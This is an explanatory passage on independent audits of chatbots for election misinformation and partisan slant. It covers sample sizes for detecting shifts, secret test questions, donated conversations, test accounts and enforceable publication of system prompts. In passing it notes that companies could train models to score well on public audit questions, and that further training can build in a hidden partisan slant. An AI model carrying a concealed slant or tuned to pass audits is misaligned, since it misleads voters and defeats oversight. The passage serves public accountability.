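Independent audits can find problems that companies miss or prefer not to publish. Bode and Groome report that Mark Krass of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested six chatbots with election conspiracy theories, possible deepfakes and requests for deceptive images. The chatbots showed promise in rejecting the conspiracy theories. Audits can also lead to changes. For example, Amazon paused Alexa's voter guides after The Washington Post sent it questions.

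A single audit soon goes out of date, because a company can change its model or system prompt at any time. Asking the same questions every week would show when answers shifted, but auditors need many answers to tell a real shift from chance. If an update raised the share of a chatbot's answers favouring one party from 50% to 60%, an auditor would need roughly 390 independent answers from before the update and 390 from after it for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Rating that many answers is cheap with software but expensive with human raters. If the questions are public, a company could train its model to do well on them, so auditors should keep some secret.

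Auditors also need to test what voters actually use. The Princeton audit did this through people's own ChatGPT accounts, which let it measure the effect of memory. Researchers can also study conversations that users donate. Bode and Groome report that Jonathan Nagler of New York University used donated ChatGPT conversations and data from Grok, and found that between 5% and 18% of queries were political. Donated conversations show what people ask, but donors may hold back sensitive ones, and researchers can't rerun them with a different model or setting.

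Companies could give auditors test accounts that behave exactly like customers' accounts, with search, memory and the current system prompt. Auditors could then create test users who differ only in party. Neither the US purchasing rules nor the company policies above give researchers working for the public this access.

If companies published their system prompts, hiding instructions would be riskier for them. But a promise to publish the real prompts has to be enforceable, since nobody outside xAI could confirm that the Grok prompts it published were the ones in use. One remedy could follow the GSA clause, which requires contractors to report, within a week, any change that materially increases bias. A similar duty to inform the public, with a penalty for false reports, would also cover ordinary chatbots.

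Even an accurate system prompt reveals nothing about a slant that comes from further training, as in Rozado's two partisan models.
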